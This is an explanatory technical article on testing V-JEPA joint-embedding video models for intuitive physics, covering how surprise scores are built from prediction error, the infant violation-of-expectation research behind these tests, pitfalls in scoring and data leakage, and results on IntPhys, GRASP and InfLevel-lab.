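# Testing joint-embedding video models for intuitive physics and object knowledge

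## Background: video models that predict representations, and the infant experiments behind the tests

Joint-embedding video models are neural networks that learn from unlabelled video by predicting parts of a clip that are hidden during training. They predict representations of those parts rather than their pixels. A representation is a list of numbers that encodes what a patch of video contains. The main examples are the V-JEPA (video joint-embedding predictive architecture) models, which researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, introduced in 2024 and have since extended twice.

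Since such a model learns only by watching, researchers have asked whether it acquires intuitive physics, the everyday knowledge that a ball behind a sofa is still there, that a cup cannot pass through a table, and that things fall when nothing holds them up. The tests for it come from developmental psychology, where experimenters have long had to work out what babies expect without being able to ask them.

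### How V-JEPA learns

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) describes the first V-JEPA models, which were trained on about two million public videos without labels or text. Each training clip has 16 frames spread over two to three seconds, usually at 224 by 224 pixels. V-JEPA cuts the clip into blocks, called tubelets, that are 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames deep. At that size, a clip has a 14-by-14 grid of tubelets for each of its eight pairs of frames, or 1,568 in all. Each tubelet becomes one token, a single feature vector.

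The procedure then hides an average of about 90% of the clip's tokens. It draws large rectangles, either eight that each cover about 15% of the frame or two that each cover about 70%, lets them overlap, and removes everything under them. The rectangles stay in place through all 16 frames, because neighbouring frames look so alike that a network could otherwise fill a gap by copying from the frame before. Their size matters too. When Bardes and colleagues hid 90% of the patches at scattered positions instead, accuracy on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, fell from 67.4% to 46.4%.

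Three networks do the rest. The encoder, a transformer, processes only the tokens that remain visible and turns each into a feature vector that also reflects the others. The predictor, a smaller transformer, receives these vectors together with one placeholder for each hidden position, which tells it where and when in the clip the gap lies and nothing about what is in it. Its output is a guess at the feature vector that belongs there. The target encoder, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, supplies the right answers: it processes the full clip with nothing hidden, and training pushes the predictor to match its vectors at the hidden positions. The loss is the average distance between the guesses and the answers:

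L = (1/M) Σₖ ‖ŝₖ − sₖ‖₁

M is the number of hidden tokens, ŝₖ is the predictor's vector for hidden position k, and sₖ is the target encoder's vector for the same position. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the two vectors.

Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to lower this loss. It never adjusts the target encoder directly. After each step the target encoder's weights θ̄ move a little towards the encoder's weights θ, as a moving average:

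θ̄ ← α θ̄ + (1 − α) θ

The factor α starts at 0.998, so a single step closes at most 0.2% of the gap.

This arrangement is meant to prevent the encoder and the target encoder from both returning the same constant vector for every video. The predictor could match that vector perfectly, and the loss would be zero with nothing learned. Bardes and colleagues adapt an argument from earlier work on images to explain why training tends to avoid this outcome. Under an L1 loss, the best prediction is the median of the target values compatible with the visible part of the clip, and the remaining error comes from the spread of the targets around that median. Because no gradient reaches the targets, the encoder cannot reduce this spread by shrinking them and can do so only by passing on more information about the clip, which leaves fewer compatible target values. The argument assumes that the predictor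 stays close to its optimum, and the hypothesis is that the target encoder changes slowly enough to give it time to do so.

The constant solution still has a loss of zero, so the argument gives a reason to expect training to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that it will. When Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) retrained V-JEPA for *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, they cut the learning-rate schedule short because a rate too close to zero would make the encoders partially collapse.

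Learned targets can also leave things out. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the successor model, contrasts the predictable path of a moving object with the unpredictable position of every leaf on a tree. Training strengthens features of the visible patches that help to predict the hidden ones, and the position of one leaf helps to predict very little, so the model can lose detail about the leaves while still representing the moving object. In a test, the model may therefore show no reaction to an impossible event simply because training has discarded the detail that the event changed.

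VideoMAE, a comparable model, also learns by filling in hidden parts of a clip, but it predicts the missing pixel values, so its error includes details as small as individual leaves. Bardes and colleagues trained the same network to predict either representations or pixels. On Kinetics-400, a set of human-action videos in which appearance is often enough to identify the action, the network scored 73.7% when trained on representations and 68.6% when trained on pixels. The scores were much closer on the motion-centred Something-Something v2, at 66.2% and 66.0%.

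### V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1

Assran and colleagues kept the training objective and scaled up nearly everything else. The training set grew from 2 million to 22 million samples, with more than a million hours of video. The encoder grew from 300 million parameters to over a billion, and training increased from 90,000 steps to 252,000. A final phase used clips of up to 64 frames at higher resolution. They also replaced the fixed position codes with rotary ones, which encode relative position and made the largest models more stable to train. Average accuracy over six classification tasks rose by 4.0 points, to 88.2%. That gain is modest for a tenfold increase in data and a threefold increase in model size, though none of the six tasks measures intuitive physics.

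The 2026 version changed the training objective. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that V-JEPA 2's features described whole scenes well but their parts poorly. A linear classifier trained to label every patch of an image from the frozen features (the model's own weights stay as released) reached an overlap score of only 22.2 out of 100 on ADE20K, a standard test of this skill. The paper's explanation is that the loss covers only hidden positions, so nothing in it ties a visible patch's vector to that patch, and the vector can fill up with information about the whole scene.

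To check this, they added a loss term for the visible patches. The score rose to 33.8, but accuracy on Something-Something v2 dropped from 72.8% to 62.5%. Also applying the loss to intermediate layers of the encoder raised accuracy back to 72.1%. The finished model reached 47.9 on ADE20K and 77.7% on Something-Something v2, with far more training images, separate input layers for images and videos, an encoder of two billion parameters, and a last training phase at higher resolution.

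The repair matters to researchers looking for representations of objects in these models, because a token in V-JEPA 2 does not reliably encode what is at its location. If a researcher cannot decode an object from that token, the information may be missing from the model or stored in other tokens.

### The infant experiments

Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the study of early cognition for much of the twentieth century, observed that babies younger than eight or nine months do not search for a toy they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that babies this young do not understand that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Critics argued that the babies fail to search because they are bad at carrying out actions in sequence, and they would have to lift a cloth and then grasp the toy under it.

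Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore built a test that requires nothing of the baby except looking. It uses habituation: experimenters show the same event over and over until the baby's looking time has dropped to a set level, and then show something else. Babies generally look longer at what is new. In this case 21 infants, on average five months and twelve days old, watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. Once they had habituated, an experimenter put a box behind the screen, in its path. In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event it carried on through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone, and on its return revealed the box standing where it had been. (The trick was a one-way mirror and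 a switch of lighting between two identical stages.)

The infants had already tired of the 180-degree swing, so if they cared only about the screen's movement, they should have looked longer at the shorter, unfamiliar swing. Instead, they looked longer at the 180-degree swing, which was impossible with the box in the way. The preference disappeared when the box stood to the side, which rules out a simple liking for big swings. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reports that Baillargeon later found the same effect at four and a half months and, among babies who habituated quickly, at three and a half.

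Psychologists call this a violation-of-expectation test: a comparison of responses to a possible event and to a matched impossible one. The drawbridge experiment tests two beliefs at once, because the full swing is impossible only if the box still exists and solid things cannot share a space. A later experiment by Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues, from 1992, also tests both beliefs. As Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe it, a screen hid the end of a ball's path towards a wall. When the screen lifted, the ball lay either in front of the wall or beyond it, and infants looked longer when it lay beyond. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, describe the aim of such tests as finding out whether infants realise that a hidden object still exists, that it keeps its features and its place, and that it obeys the same rules as visible objects.

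### What long looking shows

Psychologists still disagree about why infants look longer. On the conceptual reading, the infant has an expectation about objects and notices that it has been violated. On the perceptual reading, a feature of the display, such as its novelty, familiarity or motion, holds the infant's gaze, and no belief about objects is involved.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, revisited the drawbridge experiment with the perceptual interpretation in mind. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a short swing up to a block, or a full swing apparently through a block. They then showed every infant all three events and a short swing with no block. They concluded that preferences for the novel and the familiar determined how long the infants looked. Paulus (2022) argued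 that infant researchers should stop using the violation-of-expectation method altogether, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it as an important tool.

Some experiments are hard for the perceptual side to explain. In one from 1987, which Margoni and colleagues describe, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half but did not appear in the window. Infants aged five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit making the same trip. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and two short rabbits in the same arrangement. These infants showed no such difference, apparently because two rabbits would explain the empty window. Both groups watched the same test events, so the appearance of those events cannot explain why the groups differed. A sceptic would have to argue that the preview changed which display felt familiar.

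Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants and measured the effects of visual novelty and unexpectedness in the same data. Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at a new but unsurprising event than at the last habituation event, and 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at the unsurprising one. The standardised effects, 0.24 and 0.29, are both small and statistically indistinguishable. Habituation before the test increased the response to visual novelty but did not change the response to unexpectedness. Older infants reacted less to unexpected events than younger infants did, but no differently to new ones. This suggests that a single novelty reflex does not produce both effects, because the same factors should then influence both.

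That is good evidence against reducing the whole literature to perceptual preference. It is weaker support for any particular claim, because the pooled studies cover expectations about people's actions as well as about objects, and the average may be somewhat inflated. One check for publication bias found the lopsided pattern that appears when weak results from small studies go unpublished, but another check did not. Brain scans also count against a purely perceptual account, though only indirectly, because the participants were adults. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2023) showed 32 adults videos like those used in infant experiments. Early visual areas responded equally to expected and unexpected events, while a region involved in physical reasoning responded selectively to unexpected physical ones. Even Margoni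 and colleagues, who favour the conceptual reading, hold that each new result needs its own controls against the perceptual one.

### From infants to video models

The machine versions of these tests take over the infant researchers' catalogue of physical rules. The definitions below follow Garrido and colleagues.

| Property | Rule | An event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Objects do not appear from nothing or vanish, and they go on existing when hidden | A ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and the space behind the screen is empty |
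| Continuity | Objects move along connected paths and do not jump from place to place | A toy goes behind one screen and emerges from behind another without crossing the gap between them |
| Solidity | Objects do not pass through one another | A ball rolls towards a wall and ends up on the far side |
| Shape constancy | Objects do not change shape by themselves | A ball goes behind a screen and a cube comes out |
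| Support | Objects are stable on a platform and fall once they leave it | A hand pushes a box off the edge of a platform, and the box hovers beside it |
| Gravity | Objects with nothing under them fall | A hand lets go of a ball in the air, and the ball stays there |

The boundaries between these properties are partly conventional. If a ball gets past a wall while a screen hides both, the video looks the same whether the ball passed through the wall, which violates solidity, or vanished on one side and reappeared on the other, which violates continuity. Garrido and colleagues relabelled one dataset's "continuity" events as object permanence because the set-up resembled the permanence tests elsewhere. A score for one property therefore measures how a model handles a particular kind of staged event at least as much as it measures the model's grasp of a principle.

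Computer scientists were using the method before V-JEPA existed. ADEPT, which Kevin Smith and colleagues presented in 2019, converts each frame into a rough list of objects, predicts their motion with a physics simulator and measures how much the next frame differs from the prediction. PLATO, from Luis Piloto and colleagues in 2022, learns how objects move from videos in which their outlines are already marked. V-JEPA receives no object outlines. Its tokens correspond to squares of the image, so anything in the model that corresponds to an object must have been learned from ordinary video.

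For V-JEPA, the counterpart of looking time is prediction error, the distance between the representation the model predicts for the coming frames and the representation of the frames that actually follow. Unlike an infant, a frozen model does not habituate, so excluding perceptual explanations depends entirely on how closely the possible and impossible videos match. The test also uses the predictor in a way it was not trained for. In training, the hidden regions run through the whole clip, so the predictor can use visible patches from earlier, simultaneous and later frames, whereas in the test it has only earlier frames.

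These indirect tests are necessary because a V-JEPA model outputs only feature vectors. It can't state that a ball is behind the screen or produce a picture of what comes next, so researchers have to infer what it predicts. Bardes and colleagues trained a separate image generator to turn the predictor's vectors into pictures, and in some of them objects stay consistent after partial occlusion. But the generator adds its own detail, which differs between samples, so only what recurs across many samples can be attributed to the predictor.

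Suppose a ball has rolled behind a screen. There are three separate things to ask about it:

- Can an observer decode the hidden ball from the encoder's features, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained on them?
- Does the predictor carry the ball forward, so that its predictions for later frames still include it?
- Does a planner that uses the model to choose a robot's actions make any use of the ball?

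Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The encoder's features may represent the ball even if the predictor's output does not. The surprise tests are even weaker evidence about planning, because planning uses a different predictor. For robot control, Assran and colleagues kept V-JEPA 2's encoder frozen and trained a new, action-conditioned predictor on top of it, using less than 62 hours of robot video.

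## Turning prediction error into a measure of surprise

Garrido and colleagues turn V-JEPA's prediction error into a surprise score by measuring it repeatedly over the course of a video and combining the results into one number. The arithmetic is simple but requires choosing several settings, and changing a setting can shift accuracy by more than ten percentage points, even with the same weights and videos.

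### From one window to one score

The procedure takes a window of 16 or 32 frames and splits it in two. The first C frames are the context, and C is called the context length. The other M frames are the future that the model has to predict. The encoder processes only the context, and the predictor fills in the vectors of the future frames just as it fills in hidden patches during training. The target encoder processes the whole window, and the procedure keeps only its vectors for the future frames. The surprise score at time t is the L1 distance between the predicted vectors and the target encoder's:

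S(t) = ‖ P(E(frames t to t+C−1)) − Ē(frames t to t+C+M−1) ‖₁

E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is the target encoder with its output cut down to the last M frames. The window then moves on by two frames and the calculation starts again, so a video yields a series of scores for windows starting at frames 1, 3, 5 and so on. Two formulas reduce the series to a single number, where N is the number of windows:

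Average surprise = (1/N) Σ S(t)

Maximum surprise = max S(t)

(The published formula for the average divides by the number of frames. With a step of two frames, that would make every average less than half the maximum, and the reported averages are nearly as large as the maxima, so the actual calculation must divide by the number of windows.)

For a matched pair of videos, the quantity of interest is the relative surprise:

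Relative surprise = score of the impossible video − score of its possible partner

A pair counts as correct if this difference is above zero. Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and guessing gives 50%. The scores have no natural unit. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) compares their size only within one model, because each model has its own representations and error scale.

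### Averages for pairs, maxima for single videos

Suppose that in video A, a ball rolls behind a screen, the screen drops, and the ball is there. Video B is identical until the screen drops, but the space behind it is empty. Video C shows an unrelated, physically possible event with a busier background.

| Window starts at frame | A: possible | B: impossible partner of A | C: possible, busier scene |
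|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 13 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| **Average** | **0.550** | **0.560** | **0.575** |
| **Maximum** | **0.58** | **0.59** | **0.58** |

The relative surprise of B over A is 0.010 by the average and 0.01 by the maximum, so both rules rank this pair correctly. Suppose a second ball rolls into view in both videos and raises the error at frame 5 to 0.62. Both maxima become 0.62, so the maximum can no longer separate the two videos. Both averages rise by 0.005, so the difference between them stays at 0.010. The average suits pairs because whatever the two videos share cancels out and every window in which they differ counts.

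When a video has no partner to compare it with, the error from ordinary content such as the background doesn't cancel out. Average error makes the possible video C look more surprising than the impossible video B, because C's background adds a little error to every window, while B's missing ball affects only three. Maximum error ranks B above C because it depends only on each video's worst window. The maximum works as long as the violation causes a higher peak in error than anything ordinary in the other videos.

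The measured differences in surprise are about as small as the invented ones. Garrido and colleagues report them for IntPhys, a set of computer-rendered videos in which simple objects move and pass behind screens. On its object-permanence videos, the average surprise for possible videos was about 0.56. Impossible videos scored an average of 0.0078 higher than their possible partners, an increase of 1.4%. The standard deviation among possible videos was 0.0157, twice that difference.

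Pairs are still easy to rank, because the simulator aligns the two videos pixel by pixel and their scores rise and fall together. The difference within a pair had a standard deviation of only 0.0063, compared with a spread of 0.012 among the possible videos and among the impossible ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.93 between the two scores in a pair. The mean difference was 1.2 standard deviations above zero, which over 60 pairs gives a t statistic of 9.7, far larger than chance would produce.

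For single videos, the same 0.0078 gap has to be detected despite the full variation in scores between scenes. If the scores followed bell curves with the measured means and spreads, a randomly chosen impossible video would outscore a randomly chosen possible one only about 65% of the time. Using the maximum widens the gap to roughly 0.03, and the same calculation then gives about 86%.

A much larger private test set, with 3,600 videos per property, confirms the pattern. For permanence, the error rate on pairs was 0.28% with the average and 4.4% with the maximum. The error rate on single videos, measured as how often a possible video outscored an impossible one, was 38.3% with the average and 19.2% with the maximum. The maximum is not always better for single videos. When the violation of continuity happened behind a screen, the maximum had an error rate of 43.9%, against 31.3% for the average.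 A hidden event may produce a weaker rise in surprise, spread over more windows.

Single videos matter because a person can judge one without seeing its partner. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) had human raters do this, and describes the single-video test as conceptually harder for models because some scenes are less predictable than others to begin with. The same problem affects any attempt to use surprise as an alarm, which needs a fixed threshold, so a model with near-perfect pairwise accuracy can still be useless as an alarm. Hristov and colleagues fitted a threshold for a large V-JEPA 2 model on 24 rendered set-ups of a falling ball and applied it unchanged to 256 new ones. It flagged 69% of the possible clips as impossible and missed 23% of the impossible ones, giving an average accuracy of 53.9% across the two kinds of clip, barely above chance.

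### Context length and frame rate

Garrido and colleagues tried several frame rates and context lengths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 frames in a 16-frame window, and twice those lengths in a 32-frame window. They reported the best context length for each physical property, chosen on the same videos they used for the test. They explain that most of the datasets have no separate validation videos, and that scenes within a property are so alike that a validation set would reveal what is in the test set. They fairly describe the results as the best performance the model can reach. They also point out that infants are not told which property an experiment tests.

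Picking the best of several results inflates the score. If a model guesses on 60 pairs, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so the best of five independent attempts would average about 57.5%. The real inflation should be smaller because the attempts use the same videos, which makes them far from independent. Garrido and colleagues also compare V-JEPA with untrained networks. A baseline that gets the same choice of context length has the same advantage, so the margin over untrained networks is more informative than the margin over 50%. The same caution applies to the results of Bordes and colleagues, who ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and, except on their held-out videos, report the best run for each column of results.

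V-JEPA's accuracy does not depend heavily on the choice of context length. It fell only a little when Garrido and colleagues fixed the context at two frames for every property and dataset. Context length mattered most on GRASP, another simulated dataset, but it also mattered there for untrained networks, which suggests that quirks in the videos cause the effect.

Such a short context works surprisingly well. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model can more easily carry a visible ball forward over a long prediction than recover one that was visible early in the context and then hidden. A short context may also help because it is closer to the training conditions. V-JEPA is trained with about 90% of its tokens hidden. Two context frames out of 16 leave 87.5% hidden, whereas ten leave only 37.5%.

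The test hides whole frames, so the predictor lacks the visible patches from the same moment that help it in training. To see how much this mismatch matters, Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA, hiding the last quarter of each clip as well as the usual blocks. Accuracy on IntPhys seemed to get slightly worse, though it should have risen if the mismatch had been lowering it.

The context length also determines what kind of knowledge the test can detect. At the 7.5 frames per second used for IntPhys, two frames cover about a quarter of a second, and the prediction covers the next 1.9 seconds. If a ball went behind a screen before those two frames, it is missing from the input, and the model could not be expected to include it in its prediction. High accuracy with two context frames is therefore evidence that the model can extrapolate from the last frames in which an object is visible, but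 little evidence that it can remember an object through a long period out of sight.

At a lower frame rate, the same number of frames covers more time, but motion is jerkier. Garrido and colleagues used windows of 2.1 seconds on IntPhys, 3.2 seconds on GRASP and 5.3 seconds on InfLevel-lab, a dataset of filmed scenes. An event that lasts longer than the window cannot be tested properly at any context length.

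### The minimum rule

On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues avoid choosing a context length. For each starting frame they compute the surprise with every context length and keep the smallest value:

S_min(t) = min over C of S(t, C)

They then average these minima over the video, or take the largest. Taking the minimum is meant to remove peaks caused by ordinary events. Suppose an object rolls into view at frame 6 of a window. The error is large with two context frames, because the object has not yet appeared, but ordinary with eight, because the context already includes it. Taking the minimum keeps the lower error.

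But an object that suddenly appears at frame 6 is also part of an eight-frame context, so the rule lowers the surprise peaks of impossible videos as well as possible ones. In a 16-frame window with contexts of up to ten frames, only an event in the last six frames is in the future for every context length. Whether the rule helps therefore depends on which peaks it lowers more, and that can differ from model to model.

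Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, scored the V-JEPA 2 models on IntPhys under both rules, using average surprise throughout. The models are vision transformers (ViT) that Meta released publicly in three sizes.

| Released V-JEPA 2 model | Two context frames | Minimum over context lengths |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (smallest) | 61.4% | 45.0% |
| ViT-H | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| ViT-g (largest) | 54.2% | 48.9% |

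Two frames was also the best single context length for all three models. Switching to the minimum rule lowered ViT-H's score by 14 points and dropped the other two models below chance.

Some of that drop may come from how Xie and Alanwar implemented the rule. Bordes and colleagues report 87.2% on IntPhys for V-JEPA 2 ViT-H and 98.3% for a first-generation V-JEPA of the same size. The 84.2% with two context frames is close to the published V-JEPA 2 figure, but the 70.0% is far below both. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that their minimum rule does not reproduce published numbers, and they use it only to compare their own models. They kept the window size and frame rate fixed, while Garrido and colleagues tried several of each. They also compared each possible video with both impossible videos from its scene, which gives 360 pairs, while Garrido and colleagues based their statistics on 180.

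The differences between model sizes are harder to explain. The largest model scores close to chance, while the middle one scores 84.2% under the same rule and on the same videos. Accuracy therefore doesn't rise steadily with model size, and Xie and Alanwar don't explain why. An accuracy quoted for "V-JEPA 2" on IntPhys is hard to interpret without the model size and the scoring rule.

### When the future leaks into the context

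All of these scores assume that the context vectors contain no information about the future frames. That holds only if the future frames are removed before the encoder runs, because each vector the encoder produces depends on its whole input. If a program encodes all 16 frames and then selects the tokens of the first 12, those tokens already contain information about the last four, which the predictor is supposed to predict.

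This mistake is easy to make with standard software. The Transformers library distributes the V-JEPA 2 models of Assran and colleagues with a setting named context_mask. According to the library's documentation, this setting selects which of the encoder's output vectors go to the predictor. The name suggests that it hides part of the video from the encoder, but the encoder has already processed the full clip before the setting takes effect. By default, the predictor receives the vectors of every frame.

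Hristov and colleagues used this implementation in one of their experiments and acknowledge the problem. Their results also give an idea of its size. They changed the colours in only the last four frames of 16-frame clips, leaving the 12 context frames untouched. If the context had been cleanly separated from the future frames, only the target would have changed, but the prediction changed too. By their accounting, the change in the target raised the error by 0.0029 and the change in the prediction lowered it by 0.0036, so the total error fell slightly. They don't present this breakdown as a causal estimate, but any change in the prediction proves that information leaked from the future frames.

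In a violation-of-expectation test, a leak like this would probably make the measured surprise too low, because the context would already contain signs of the impossible event. The remedy is to cut the video before encoding it, as the formula of Garrido and colleagues requires. Hristov and colleagues cut the video this way in their falling-ball experiment, and Xie and Alanwar remove the hidden tokens from the encoder's input when they study hidden objects. Researchers can check their code by editing only the future frames and confirming that the prediction stays the same.

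## Results on the first three benchmarks: IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel-lab

Garrido and colleagues applied their surprise score to three existing sets of matched videos. For their main V-JEPA model, a ViT-H trained on the original two million videos, the impossible video got the higher score in 98% of pairs on IntPhys (95% confidence interval 95–99%), 66% on GRASP (64–68%) and 62% on InfLevel-lab (60–63%). Guessing gives 50% on all three. The gap between 98% and 62% is limited evidence about the model, because the benchmarks cover different properties and differ greatly in how carefully they match their videos.

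### The three sets of videos

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) presents videos rendered with a game engine. The videos show one to three simple objects, still or moving, and in many of them a screen rises in front of the objects and comes down again. They test object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. They don't test solidity, so the 98% result is not evidence about it.

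The videos come in sets of four. For permanence, a set combines two beginnings (one object or two) with two endings (one object or two). The number of objects stays the same in the two possible videos and changes in the two impossible ones. Every frame of an impossible video also occurs in a possible one, so no single frame shows that a video is impossible. A model whose error rises with the number of objects in view would score 50%, because it would be right when an extra object appears from nowhere and wrong when one of two objects vanishes.

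The change happens in full view in half of the scenarios and behind the screen in the other half. Only the hidden changes test whether a model keeps track of something it cannot see. Garrido and colleagues used both the public development set and the much larger private test set. They report 120 videos per property in the development set, while Riochet and colleagues report 360.

GRASP is larger and less tightly controlled. Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2023) used the Unity game engine to build 16 tests, each with 128 possible and 128 impossible ten-second videos. The tests cover eight properties, and some count towards more than one because an impossible event can have several explanations. For example, a ball that ends up behind a barrier may have rolled through it or jumped past it. Jassim and colleagues wanted to question language models about one video at a time. Garrido and colleagues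 instead treated the videos as pairs and found that even untrained networks could reach high accuracy on some of them, so the two videos in a pair must differ in ways unrelated to physics.

InfLevel-lab is the only one of the three with real footage. Weihs, Yuile and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI*, modelled it on infant experiments. Its videos, about 4,000 in total, were filmed in an infant-research laboratory and show a person handling cups, tubes and small objects. They come in pairs that differ only in the trick and, slightly, in the lighting. The benchmark covers gravity, solidity and the property that Garrido and colleagues relabelled as object permanence. Weihs and colleagues ran 60 experiments with ten types of video network and found that all of them performed at or near chance. Adults get nearly every video right, according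 to AI2, the institute that released the benchmark.

### Results by property

To examine each property more closely, Garrido and colleagues used a ViT-L, a smaller model than their flagship. They trained it five times, from different random starting points, on HowTo100M, a collection of about 1.2 million instructional videos. They compared the five trained models with 20 untrained networks. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

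| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA ViT-L | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 (7.6) | 51.4 (1.0) |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 (6.2) | 51.2 (1.2) |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 (7.8) | 51.7 (1.2) |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 (7.8) | 54.1 (5.9) |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 (6.1) | 55.0 (5.0) |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 (3.0) | 58.4 (10.5) |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 (2.4) | 55.3 (4.3) |
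| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 (2.4) | 54.3 (4.2) |
| GRASP | Colour constancy, solidity, collision | No significant gain | – |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1 (2.9) | 52.5 (3.5) |
| InfLevel-lab | Gravity, solidity | No significant gain | – |

Training clearly helps with permanence, continuity and shape on IntPhys, with support on GRASP, and with permanence in the filmed videos. The evidence for permanence and continuity on GRASP is weaker. The p-values are 0.005 and 0.014, and the table has 14 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, would lower the threshold to about 0.0036, and both p-values are above that.

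Garrido and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on solidity and collision in GRASP: the model sees too few frames per second to follow precise contact, and objects may not interact often enough in the training videos. The result may also be specific to this model. *Time-JEPA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a large V-JEPA 2.1 model on GRASP with a fixed context of two frames. The model averaged 50.7% over the eight properties, which is near chance, but it scored 100% on support, 82% on solidity, 36% on inertia and 0% on collision. Guessing would not produce 0% on 128 collision pairs. The model's error was higher for the possible video every time, perhaps because an object that stays put when hit is easier to predict than one that gets knocked away.

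Chance accuracy on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab is weak evidence that V-JEPA doesn't understand these properties, for a different reason. In the gravity videos, which Weihs and Kembhavi describe in *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, a person holds a cup whose bottom may have been cut out. A dropped pen should stay inside if the cup has a bottom and fall through if it doesn't. A demonstration before the main event shows which cup it is. The solidity videos similarly depend on whether a cover has a back. V-JEPA's window on this benchmark spans 5.3 seconds and doesn't reach back to the demonstration, so both outcomes are compatible with what the model has seen. The overall 62% is therefore an average over three properties, two of which the model lacks the information to judge.

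Garrido and colleagues tried to get around this by relabelling the videos as if every cup had a bottom and every cover had a back. Accuracy rose for V-JEPA, but also for the untrained networks. In the relabelled gravity videos, the impossible event includes an object bouncing on the table, which is harder to predict than an object at rest, regardless of what a model knows about cups. The researchers therefore trust the permanence result more.

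The extra surprise may also not come from the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and frames in which the object differs between the two videos of a pair, and measured surprise only there. They tried this on Physical Concepts, another rendered benchmark, with a small V-JEPA model partway through training on footage from children's head cameras. The local and whole-frame scores gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the whole-frame score was correct, so the right answer came from surprise outside the marked region. But the original ViT-H model's accuracy on continuity rose from about 68% to 73% when Xu and Cai counted only the marked region. This is somewhat reassuring about the flagship results, though it comes from a different set of videos.

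### Comparisons with other models

Garrido and colleagues also tested three models from 2023 and 2024: VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL from Alibaba and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. All three scored only slightly above untrained networks.

VideoMAEv2 makes predictions, so the researchers could measure its surprise as they did V-JEPA's, but with pixel values instead of representations. The language models output only text, so Garrido and colleagues showed them both videos of a pair, in shuffled order, and asked which one broke the laws of physics. An answer such as "both are plausible" counted as an error. Gemini gave such answers 10–15% of the time, so random guessing on the other pairs would give it a score of only about 43–45%. The surprise score always produces a choice, which gives V-JEPA a small advantage. Qwen2-VL always chose, but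 it often assigned each video a probability close to 50%.

A language model has to detect the violation and report it in words, whereas V-JEPA's score comes straight from its internal error, so the two methods don't measure quite the same thing. Garrido and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show that language models or pixel predictors are incapable of intuitive physics. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

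Newer results have already overturned some of the earlier findings. In *Back to the Features*, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) ran the three benchmarks on COSMOS, a four-billion-parameter video generator, and on their own DINO-world, which trains a predictor on top of a frozen image encoder. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) adds results for VideoMAEv2, for V-JEPA 2 models retrained on a smaller dataset, and for SALT, whose encoder learns to match a frozen network trained to reconstruct pixels.

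| Model | Source of the scores | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA ViT-H | Garrido and colleagues | 98 | 66 | 62 |
| V-JEPA ViT-H | Baldassarre and colleagues | 89.4 | 73.0 | 59.9 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, retrained | *Rethinking JEPA* | 96.9 | 53.0 | 57.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H, retrained | *Rethinking JEPA* | 88.5 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| SALT ViT-H | *Rethinking JEPA* | 95.8 | 58 | 58.2 |
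| DINO-world | Baldassarre and colleagues | 91.3 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | *Rethinking JEPA* | 59.4 | 61.3 | 54.4 |
| COSMOS-4B | Baldassarre and colleagues | 99.5 | 60.1 | 44.8 |

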